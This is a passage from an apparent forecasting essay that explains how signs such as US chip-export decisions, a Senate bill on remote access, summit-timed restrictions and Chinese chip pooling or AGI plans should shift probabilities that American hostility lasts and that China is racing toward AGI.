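Another hostile year is only 1.2 times as likely if the shift is lasting, so by the same arithmetic it raises a 50% probability that the shift is lasting to 55%. A clear end to hostility is ten times as likely if the shift isn't lasting, and would lower that probability from 50% to 9%. Forecasters should therefore change their estimates slightly after each new restriction and substantially if an important old one is lost.

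In the table, "slightly" means the sign should move a 50% probability by about five percentage points, "up" or "down" alone means 10 to 20 points, and "strongly" means 30 or more. These sizes are judgements.

| Sign | Chance that American hostility is lasting | Chance that China is racing |
|---|---|---|
| The Senate passes the House bill on remote access | Up | No change |
| BIS licenses Blackwell chips for China | Down strongly | No change |
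| Washington issues a new restriction just before a summit | Up slightly | No change |
| The truce lapses and no new deal follows within three months | Up | Up slightly |
| Washington funds a national AGI project | Up strongly | Up |
| The next president keeps the limits on advanced chips | Up strongly | No change |
| Beijing moves companies' chips into one project | Up slightly | Up strongly |
| A Chinese state plan sets a date for AGI | Up slightly | Up |
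| Chinese laboratories stop publishing their best models | No change | Up slightly |

The House passed its bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Anthropic, but the Senate had not passed it by May. The bill lapses if the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. A lapse would be weak evidence that hostility is fading, because most bills lapse. Passage would mean much more, because presidents find laws harder to trade away than BIS rules.

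Restrictions shortly before summits have become too common to be very informative. Zhang (2026) notes that on 30 April, two weeks before Trump went to Beijing, American regulators tightened their rules on electronics-testing laboratories in China and Hong Kong. The distillation advisory and the rule on remote access came just as close to the September and November summits, so another such step would not be surprising. It would be more surprising if Washington withheld a restriction that was ready, but outsiders would rarely find out.

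Pooled chips would be the most convincing of the signs about China. Transformer calls centralised computing power a necessary condition for a serious state-led effort to build AGI. Official plans are a weaker guide. China's latest five-year plan, published in March 2026, says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. A plan that set a date or a budget would be a real change, though the local officials who have to meet such targets might comply mostly in name.

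Closed models are the easiest sign to misread. In May, Anthropic observed that Chinese laboratories seemed to be keeping their best models to themselves. But a company may do that so it can charge customers, and only an order from Beijing to keep models from foreigners would point clearly to a race. Another useful sign is how long new abilities in American models take to appear in Chinese ones. If the delay grows from months to more than a year, catching up has become harder, whatever either government intends.

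Some of these signs would arrive together, and a forecaster shouldn't count them as independent evidence. If Washington funded an AGI project and Beijing pooled its chips six months later, the pooling would be strong evidence that China was now racing, but very weak evidence that it had been racing all along. Anyone who had published a conditional forecast beforehand could check whether the American project had made the Chinese one more likely.

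The best test of whether American hostility will last comes in January 2029, when a new president takes office. Trump kept most of the controls he inherited from Biden, but he had also started the campaign against Huawei, so his decision is weaker evidence of lasting hostility than the same decision by a new president would be. Scenarios set in 2027 and 2028 have to assume an answer before then.
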